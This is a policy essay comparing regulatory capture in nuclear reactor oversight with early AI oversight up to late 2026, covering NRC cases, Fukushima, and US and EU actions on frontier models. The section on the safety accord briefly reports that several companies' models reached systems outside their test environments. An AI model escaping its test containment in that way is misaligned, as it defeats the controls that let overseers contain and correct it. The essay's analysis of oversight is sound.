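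FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002 to inspect the reactor's nozzles for cracks. But all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, NRC staff concluded in September 2001 that waiting would not meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

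The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. In late November it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". The agency also learned that the operator would have other duties.

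When workers inspected the lid in March 2002, they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the coolant, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

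Before agreeing to the delay, the NRC estimated the chance of a nozzle failure at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. NRC guidance on changing a plant's licence generally rules out an increase above 1 in 100,000, so the estimate was more than five times the limit. Agency officials answered that the delay lasted only seven weeks and that they had sometimes allowed greater risks elsewhere. But GAO found that the added risk over seven weeks, about 1 in 200,000, was still ten times the acceptable level suggested in the NRC's guidance on temporary changes.

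These numbers were also too low, because the NRC had left out corrosion. The numerical limit did little to restrain officials, because no rule made it binding and the guidance was meant for a different kind of decision. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant.

### Why the NRC agreed to wait

The NRC's inspector general investigated and concluded in December 2002 that a major reason for the delay was a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The finding appears in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), a reply that NRC chairman Richard Meserve sent on behalf of all the commissioners. The inspector general noted that reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the NRC's official goals, but thought that in this case it had conflicted with the purpose of the inspections.

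The commissioners rejected this unanimously. They said the NRC considered cost only once safety was assured, and that the staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern about running the reactor until February. They pointed out that the cracks later found in the nozzles were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole when it made the decision, so the commissioners thought it unfair to judge the decision by what workers found afterwards.

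The last point is a good one, but the claim of agreement is less certain. One official told GAO's auditors that he had favoured ordering a shutdown because the data could not show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough. Others had worried about the delay but had not told managers that the plant was unsafe. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the finding about cost, because the agency had not documented the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC gave its reasons a year later in a four-page evaluation.

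GAO and the inspector general both concluded that the NRC had in effect demanded proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown. GAO called this a "Catch-22", because nobody could prove there was a leak without shutting down the plant to look. The commissioners denied that they had required absolute proof, but accepted that an order based on a breach of the plant's licence conditions would have needed a known leak.

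The NRC had also missed earlier warnings. During refuelling in 2000, a resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid but didn't realise how serious it was. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. French regulators had responded to similar cracks in the 1990s by requiring extensive inspections, and French operators had replaced many of the lids. The NRC knew this but did not think the problem was urgent. To save money, it had closed the office that studied safety problems at operating plants in 1999. In 2004 an NRC manager acknowledged an "institutional failure" over the 2000 refuelling (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*).

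In January 2006, FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC's decision had relied on the company's account of its past inspections, the only account that existed.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a doubtful case of capture. The delay favoured the company, which pursued it deliberately. But a company that deceives its regulator hasn't necessarily captured it, and the NRC's concern for cost could have come from its official goals. Politics may have partly shaped those goals. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, later said that in 1998 he had threatened to cut the budget by a third if the agency didn't change its approach.

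### The Fukushima commission

In Japan, an official inquiry did find capture. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to melt down, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, including scientists, lawyers and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded in July 2012 that the relationship between the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture", as NEI Magazine's *A manmade accident* reports.

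The commission had several kinds of evidence:

- **Earthquake checks.** After Japan tightened its seismic guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to check their existing plants. TEPCO was supposed to finish by June 2009, but privately put this off until January 2016. NISA knew that the work was late and didn't insist on it.
- **Tsunami risk.** By 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the ground the plant stood on could cut off all its power. NISA neither ordered protection nor told the public.
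- **Loss of power.** In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that plants need not prepare for a long power cut. It then asked the operators to write the justification.
- **Lobbying.** TEPCO worked through the electricity companies' federation to resist new rules. It feared that they would interrupt operations and help people who were suing to close plants.

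This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than Davis-Besse or the 737 MAX, because it involved a repeated pattern and deliberate industry pressure. The request for a written justification is especially strong evidence, since the regulator had already chosen its conclusion when it asked the companies for reasons.

But other causes contributed. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its officials may have been following government policy. They also knew less than TEPCO. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, but it did not tell NISA until four days before the disaster. The commission's investigation was also one of four into the accident, and according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased.

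Officials having too much discretion was only part of Japan's problem. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. It contrasts this with the American approach of setting an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and letting the operator work out how to meet it. On this view, TEPCO could complete every task while nobody asked about dangers the tasks didn't cover.

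In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law also restricts its staff from moving back to agencies that promote nuclear power. The new regulator has been much stricter than NISA. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the operator couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it.

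### When strict decisions accumulate

The opposite complaint about nuclear regulation is that case-by-case judgement made it steadily stricter, whether or not this made the public safer. The physicist Bernard Cohen called this "regulatory ratcheting" in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that between the early 1970s and early 1980s, regulation increased the steel needed for a typical American plant by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. New requirements also applied to half-built plants, whose owners had to tear out finished work.

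The ratchet works like the precedents in the argument against discretion, but it makes decisions stricter rather than more lenient. A company may agree to install an extra pump because a delay to its licence would cost more, and staff may then expect the next company to install one too. In the 1970s most American electricity companies could also pass their costs on to customers, so they had less reason to object. Strict decisions can therefore accumulate as easily as lenient ones, depending on who finds it worthwhile to object.

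Since the 1980s, an NRC rule has generally required the agency to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection. The rule protects companies from arbitrary demands, but it also puts the burden on the NRC to prove that a running plant needs to change.

The licensing process is expensive too. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing to have its design certified. The application was about 12,000 pages long. Supporters of reform often add that the first reactor to go from initial application to commercial operation under the NRC was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in 2023, almost half a century after the agency began work.

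There are good objections to these figures. NuScale would have had to do much of that engineering anyway to build a working reactor. Its first project collapsed in November 2023, after the NRC had certified the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen by more than half. Orders for American reactors dried up in the 1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. Vogtle's costs more than doubled, but its builders had started with an unfinished design and its main contractor went bankrupt.

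*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of workers, caused more than half the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation was only part of the reason. However, regulation can also cause some of the soft costs, because workers must be paid and supervised while they wait for an inspector.

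Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. It is even less clear how much of the increase came from officials' discretion. Some of the most expensive changes followed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and many of them were general rules rather than decisions about individual reactors.

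### Oklo's missing information

In March 2020 the California start-up Oklo applied to build the Aurora, a small 1.5-megawatt reactor, in Idaho. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022. POWER Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022) describes the Aurora as one of the first advanced reactors to come before the agency, so people watched the case closely.

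The NRC told Oklo in a letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), that it had too little information to decide and that the company was free to apply again. It did not find the reactor unsafe. Two questions were still unresolved: what the worst credible accident would be, and which of the reactor's parts should be classified as essential to safety. Oklo maintained that no part needed that classification to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. If that was right, the reactor would be unusually safe and could avoid many expensive requirements. The NRC wanted to see the calculations behind this claim.

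The agency had been flexible at first. It usually refuses to begin a full review of an application that has large gaps. For Oklo, staff instead created a two-step process, with about five months to settle the basic questions before they scheduled the rest of the review. They held public meetings, audited the company's documents and sent written questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause. It submitted two new reports in July 2021 and revised them in October, but staff thought the revisions contained no substantial new information. By then the review had been on hold at Oklo's request for about half the time.

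This is the NRC's account, and the agency had an interest in looking patient. Deciding how much information is enough takes judgement, and staff who are used to large water-cooled reactors might ask for more than they need to review a tiny one. But the letter gives dates and lists the missing information, so an outsider can check much of the account, whereas the NRC's Davis-Besse decision had no such record.

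The burden of proof also differed between the two cases, although the standard in both was adequate protection. Oklo had to show that its reactor would be safe, and when it couldn't, the NRC denied its application. At Davis-Besse, the NRC acted as though it had to show that the plant was dangerous, so missing information helped the company.

### Presidents and Congress step in

Since 2024, politicians have pushed the NRC to move faster. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties, and President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The agency must now regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. The act also cut hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists.

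President Donald Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. It ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The agency may extend a deadline only if the applicant is at fault, which would still have allowed an extension in a case like Oklo's. A cap limits the fees the agency can charge if it takes too long. This is milder than the automatic release in OpenAI's plan for CAISI, because a late NRC decision doesn't give anyone a licence.

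In the order, Trump accused the NRC of prolonging reviews because it charges by the hour. Congress sets the agency's total budget each year, so billing one applicant for more hours mostly reduces the annual fees other companies pay, which weakens the incentive to prolong reviews.

On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had given no such cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The remaining commissioners could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs over a decision the president disliked.

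Ho Nieh, who later became chairman, insists that the agency is still independent. At an energy conference in June 2026, he also argued that regulators had to license reactors faster because demand for power was growing (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

By September 2026 the NRC was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In July, Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that one proposal ran to 553 pages. The proposed changes to licensing and oversight would apply to both existing and new plants, according to gHale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The letter's signatories supported more efficient regulation but asked whether anyone had studied the changes' combined effect. They also requested every formal objection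 that NRC staff had filed.

The proposal most relevant to the choice between rules and standards concerns radiation. Current regulations require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is a standard. The NRC wants to replace it with a rule that sets fixed thresholds. The industry has often complained that companies can never stop adding precautions under the standard, because someone can always suggest another. With a fixed threshold, a company knows when it has done enough, but it has less reason to reduce doses that are already below the limit. In this case the vague standard is stricter than the rule, and an administration that wants more reactors prefers the rule.

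The NRC has also narrowed the role of its independent advisers. On 12 November 2026 it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. Routine reviews may well have wasted the committee's time, but someone now has to decide in advance which designs are novel enough to need its attention. A company in a hurry has good reason to describe its design as familiar, as Boeing did with MCAS. Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that Democrats objected in July to a bill in Congress that would also restrict independent reviews of reactors.

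### A second route to approval

On the day he signed the order about the NRC, Trump also signed one that let the Department of Energy authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. He wanted at least three operating by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies, including Oklo. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had sat on Oklo's board until he took office, and Oklo's chief executive was in the Oval Office when Trump signed the orders. Neither fact shows that Oklo got special treatment, since the department chose nine other companies too. But Oklo, which had failed to satisfy the NRC, could now apply to a department whose job included promoting nuclear power.

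The public also found it harder to follow what the second regulator required. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten more than a dozen of its safety orders, removing hundreds of pages. It had shared the new versions with the companies but not published them.

These approvals can now help a company get a commercial licence. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data and analyses from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. In the rule's summary, the agency calls this "direct leveraging" of the earlier authorisations (NRC rule of October 2026). The rule was the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under Trump's order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

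Reusing good test data is sensible. Under the rule, applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. It is unclear how closely NRC staff will check this work. In July 2025 E&E News reported that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team had told the agency to "rubber stamp" designs that the other departments had tested. After Hanson's dismissal, commissioners might find that instruction difficult to refuse.

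So far the NRC has met its deadlines. On 9 November 2026 it issued a construction permit for four reactors at a chemical plant in Texas, within the 18-month schedule. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that this was the third advanced reactor project the agency had cleared for construction that year, and that staff finished the safety review a month early. Speed alone doesn't show that the review was lax. The NRC said it used a core team of experts and worked closely with the applicant, and the company still needs a separate licence to operate the reactors. Any weakness in the reviews might take years to appear, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse did.

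Most of this looks more like political direction than capture, since an elected president gave the orders in public. In November 2026 voters gave control of Congress to the Democrats, who from January 2027 will chair the committees that oversee the NRC. But companies did lobby for faster licensing, and they benefit from it. It will be hard to tell whether the public is worse off while the first of these reactors are still under construction.

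### What went with leniency and what went with strictness

| Decision | Independent expertise | Who had to prove what | Political position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1, 1956 | Outside advisers, whom the agency overruled | Company could prove safety later | Agency also promoted nuclear power | Permit |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Agency's own staff, misled by the company | In practice, agency had to prove danger | Separate agency, under pressure to reduce burdens | Delay |
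| Fukushima, before 2011 | Weak | In practice, regulator had to justify new demands | Part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Years of delay |
| Oklo, 2022 | Agency's own staff | Company had to prove safety | Separate agency | Refusal |
| Tsuruga 2, 2024 | Regulator's own staff and outside experts | Company had to prove safety | Separate from the promoting ministry | Refusal |

Of the possible explanations, the burden of proof fits the results best. When information was missing, regulators refused a company that had to show its reactor was safe before going ahead, but delayed acting if the company could go ahead in the meantime. Five well-known cases can't prove a general law, and several conditions changed together in Japan. A plausible explanation is that officials who don't know enough tend to leave things as they are. Oklo's reactor did not exist yet and Tsuruga 2 had been idle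 since 2011, so refusing them changed nothing. Davis-Besse was running, and every week of shutdown would have cost its owner money.

Expertise mattered but was not enough. The Atomic Energy Commission ignored good advice, and NRC staff at Davis-Besse correctly suspected a problem but had neither the authority nor the evidence to act. The source of the regulator's funding explains less, since companies' fees funded the NRC both when it was lenient with Davis-Besse and when it was strict with Oklo. Congress's power to cut the budget may matter more, because it gives companies a reason to complain to legislators about a strict regulator.

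Separating regulation from promotion coincided with stricter decisions in Japan, but in the United States it did not prevent the delay at Davis-Besse and has not kept presidents from redirecting the NRC. For automated AI research, the pattern suggests that an official who must approve a training run before it starts would be in a much stronger position than one who must stop a research programme already under way, even if the law required both to prevent "unacceptable risk".

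## Signs of capture, and signs against it, in AI oversight so far

Governments have made far fewer decisions about AI models than about reactors, but by December 2026 they had made enough to examine. The European Union had a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The US government had made one company withdraw two models and asked another to hold one back. Six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and the White House had tightened its control over the government's testing centre. Critics see the industry's influence in several of these events, and they are probably right about some, but politicians had more influence on what happened than companies did.

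### How the European code changed between drafts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the makers of the most powerful models broad duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, explains that legislators left the details to a voluntary code of practice. The act is therefore mostly a standard, and the code brings it closer to a set of rules.

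Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The companies developing the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. But access doesn't show what they achieved with it, so the changes between drafts are better evidence.

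The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed the automation of AI research as a systemic risk in its own right. The final code of July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists the ability to automate research only as one of many capabilities that might contribute to a risk. Anthropic's framework treats this ability similarly.

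This change suited every company that was automating its research, but it's hard to say that companies caused it. The drafters may have thought that automation is dangerous mainly because it could lead to a loss of control, which the code already covers. But the act's preamble mentions models training other models as a possible risk, so the law didn't require the drafters to drop the separate heading.

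Companies fought much more openly over outside evaluation. The final code requires it, with exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe and for a company that can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group working on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS describes the final requirement as somewhat reduced in scope. Both exceptions leave room for argument over how similar two models are and how hard a company must look for an expert.

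The same dispute arose in several US states, which makes it possible to compare outcomes:

| Law or bill | What happened to the duty to use an outside evaluator |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Kept, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Added in July 2025, then removed; companies only disclose whether they used one |
| New York RAISE Act | In the first version, removed after fierce opposition |
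| Illinois SB 315 | Kept as a firm obligation |
| Michigan HB 4668 | In the bill, which is not close to passing |

According to CSIS, much the same companies took part in all these debates. They seem to have got what they wanted in New York and California, but not in Illinois, and only partly in Europe. So industry pressure can probably remove a duty like this, but not reliably. Meta's refusal to sign the European code in July 2025 also suggests that the pressure doesn't always work, because a company that had controlled the text would have had no reason to reject it.

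The European code looks mostly like deliberate policy, with some concessions to industry that might amount to weak capture. A fixed rule in the act would not necessarily have been stricter. CSIS reports that the member states' negotiators were reluctant from the start to put any obligations on the makers of advanced models, and companies such as Mistral were lobbying for exemptions then. The experts who later filled in the details may have asked for more than the legislators would have.

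### The executive order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model because it was very good at finding security flaws in software. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, began to consider reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on companies, as reactor licensing does.

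The administration drafted something milder, an executive order under which companies could voluntarily share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due to take place.

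Semafor reports that these three and other industry figures persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials. But one of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump himself "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. OpenAI had supported the order, so the industry was divided.

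Sacks is also hard to classify. Fortune (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March and then lobbied against the order, while Axios still called him a top Trump adviser. His call was industry influence if he was speaking for investors, but an argument inside the government if he was speaking as a member of Trump's circle. He may well have been doing both.

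Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, who works at the lobbying firm BGR and was formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the rest of the order was much the same as earlier drafts and kept parts that companies had complained about.

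The published White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. Developers help design the voluntary framework but don't set this threshold, which partly answers Khan's worry about companies writing the tests that govern them. The order also states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing.

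By Carpenter and Moss's test, the postponement is the best evidence of industry influence in the US cases, because executives acted deliberately and the revised order gave them a shorter review. It still falls short of capture and is better described as political direction encouraged by part of the industry. Trump might have postponed the order without any calls, and a single change isn't a consistent pattern. The public also may not have lost much, because a 90-day review that companies could decline was never a strong protection.

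A statute would have been harder to change with a few phone calls, and companies would have had to argue for changes in public. But it would not have been safe from their influence, since Congress lifted Boeing's deadline days before it took effect.

### Anthropic's 90 minutes

The government soon acted much more forcefully than the order had suggested. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report on how to get round the safeguards on Anthropic's technology. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*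 (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

According to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), US officials told Anthropic at one o'clock on Friday 12 June to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without details. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then signed a directive that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

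*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the directive's legal basis. One of the directive's two grounds was a regulation that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence services. Amodei had used almost the same words in his own proposal. The standard was broad enough for officials to stop a Canadian lawyer from using a chatbot. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying this ground to all foreign nationals worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

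The government had some reason to worry. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities supported a finding of risk, and a US official said the government had run its own tests. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. The government did not apply the same standard to the whole industry. Anthropic said that doing so would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

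A strict decision like this isn't corrosive capture. Amazon builds AI models too, so it could be the older kind, in which a company uses the government against a competitor. But Amazon also had a large stake in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. It is at least as likely that Amazon's warning was sincere.

Politics is a better explanation. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, and the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that officials were targeting it. The Commerce Department could have responded to that suspicion by publishing its reasons, but it did not release the directive. The article adds that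 without general safety rules, one-off private orders may be the government's only tool.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks was by then warning in public that limits on advanced models would undermine Trump's strategy. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes this to safeguards Anthropic had added, which is a simpler explanation than a response to Sacks.

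A fixed rule would probably have changed the outcome. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Under such a rule, officials would have had to either restrict every model with the same weakness or leave Anthropic's alone. But a rule written in May might not have covered this weakness, which would have left the government no quick way to respond if the danger had been as serious as it feared.

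### Were officials regularly blocking releases?

The government treated OpenAI similarly, but more politely. In late June two White House offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had not yet built the testing framework that Trump's order called for.

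The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company complied but said this should not become "the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive. When OpenAI decided to go ahead with a release in July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

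The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) generalises from such events in its plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, writing that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is well supported. The government kept its directive to Anthropic private, and its test of cyber capabilities is classified. In August officials briefed companies, reportedly including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, on a review framework that might itself stay confidential, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*.

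The word "regularly" is harder to justify. The two well-documented cases came within two weeks of each other, and both ended within weeks. The government reversed a release Anthropic had already made and delayed OpenAI's wider launch. There may have been other, unreported requests, since an informal request to a company may not leave a public record.

These interventions are strong evidence against the idea that AI companies simply get what they want. Two of the largest companies lost sales and time because of them. Weak capacity and political direction explain the interventions better than capture does, because officials faced a new danger, had no agreed procedure, and used whatever power was most readily available. But the method could still make capture easier later. Companies can see the confidential framework, which is hidden from outsiders. If officials choose which customers get early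 access, every customer also has a reason to seek those officials' favor.

ARI wants binding standards, with a separate emergency power for dangers that the standards miss. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under that system, Anthropic could still have lost its models on a Friday afternoon, but to keep the order in force past Monday, the government would have had to start justifying it to a judge.

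None of this was aimed at automated research. Trump's order concerns cyber capabilities, and its 30 days of access come before a company shares a model with outside partners. The directive did affect work inside Anthropic, apparently as a side effect, because it covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Officials exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Until then, the government restricted who could use the model for research based on citizenship, which has little to do with how dangerous the research was.

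### A "morally binding" accord

Over the summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments in the accord. The commitments had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

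| Commitment | Date set in December | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, and when the audit ends |
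| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | Companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it meets by then |

The wording on the board committee comes from a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

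The accord sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Its deadlines resemble rules in that outsiders can check them. A journalist could check on 1 January, for example, whether each company had hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with weak internal standards and an auditor who had barely started.

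Capture could produce an accord this light, but several signatories had publicly asked for more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. A company may support a strict law in public because it doesn't expect one to pass, so these plans don't prove that the companies wanted tougher terms. But Trump had long opposed AI regulation openly and didn't need companies to talk him into letting them police themselves, so deliberate policy is the best explanation. By Moss and Carpenter's reasoning, the accord may also do a little good and almost no harm, as long as legislators don't treat it as a substitute for a law.

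Turning the accord into a fixed rule would have added a penalty but little protection, since the companies would still write the standards. A law would have to set a requirement that a company could fail to meet, such as a deadline for the auditor's report or approval for a certain kind of training run. The accord does at least cover training as well as deployment, which the June order does not. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but Mascellino's account of its terms doesn't include automated research.

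### Who the government's testers report to

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious body to check what the companies report. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

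An earlier report makes the account more credible. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

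That is a reasonable aim. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. There is no public example of this, but one would now be hard to find because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress started asking why it stopped.

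The centre was already weak, and would struggle to contradict a company even if nobody interfered. It hired and lost a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. Its budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Political direction and weak capacity both explain this case much better than capture does. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the change, and OpenAI had publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that had captured its examiner would not usually ask for it to be expanded, although OpenAI could benefit from a larger centre, especially one that used measurements it had helped design.

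The move could still help companies later. A White House official works for a president who wants American AI to stay ahead, and a lenient finding would please both the president and the company. Carpenter and Moss's test would then be very hard to apply, because both motives would lead to the same decision.

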